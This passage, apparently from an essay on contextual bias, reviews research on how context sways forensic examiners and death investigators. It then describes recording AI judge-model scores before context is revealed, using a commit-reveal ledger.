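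*Science, evidence, law, and justice* notes a persistent argument that examiners should be given context because it makes their decisions more accurate. If a suspect has confessed, the prints are indeed more likely to match. But a court that hears about both the confession and the match may treat them as independent evidence, even though the confession helped to produce the match. The article also reports Bill Thompson's mathematical analysis, which found that irrelevant context can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2009) replied to critics of the original proposal in *Authors' Response*. They agreed that researchers still needed to measure how much such bias affected DNA results, but thought it would be foolish to assume in the meantime that there was no problem.

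A judgement recorded before seeing the context may still change afterwards. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* reports an experiment on how people classified deaths from a single gunshot wound. Participants relied more on the circumstances of the death than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first. Those who began with the autopsy changed their conclusions to fit the circumstances. This may have been reasonable, because a wound alone often can't show who fired the gun. The researchers suggest that order has little effect when the autopsy contributes little to the classification, as here, or when it clearly settles it. Order should matter more in cases between these extremes. Even if the verdict changes, the first one remains on record, so a reviewer can see what the context added.

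AI evaluators make this procedure easier. A school could have one copy of the judge model score the essay without the plagiarism note and give the note to another copy. If the office later withdrew its accusation, the school could use the first copy's score instead of asking the second copy to disregard the note.

The school would need to prove that it had recorded the score before revealing the note. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes a system for doing this when judge models score answers from other AI models. Each judge first publishes a coded fingerprint of its score on a shared ledger. After the names of the models that wrote the answers become public, the judge reveals its score, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. This proves that nobody changed the score afterwards, but not that the judge was unaware of the names when it scored the answers. A judge might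 also recognise a model from its writing style, so hiding the names may not make the evaluation fully blind.
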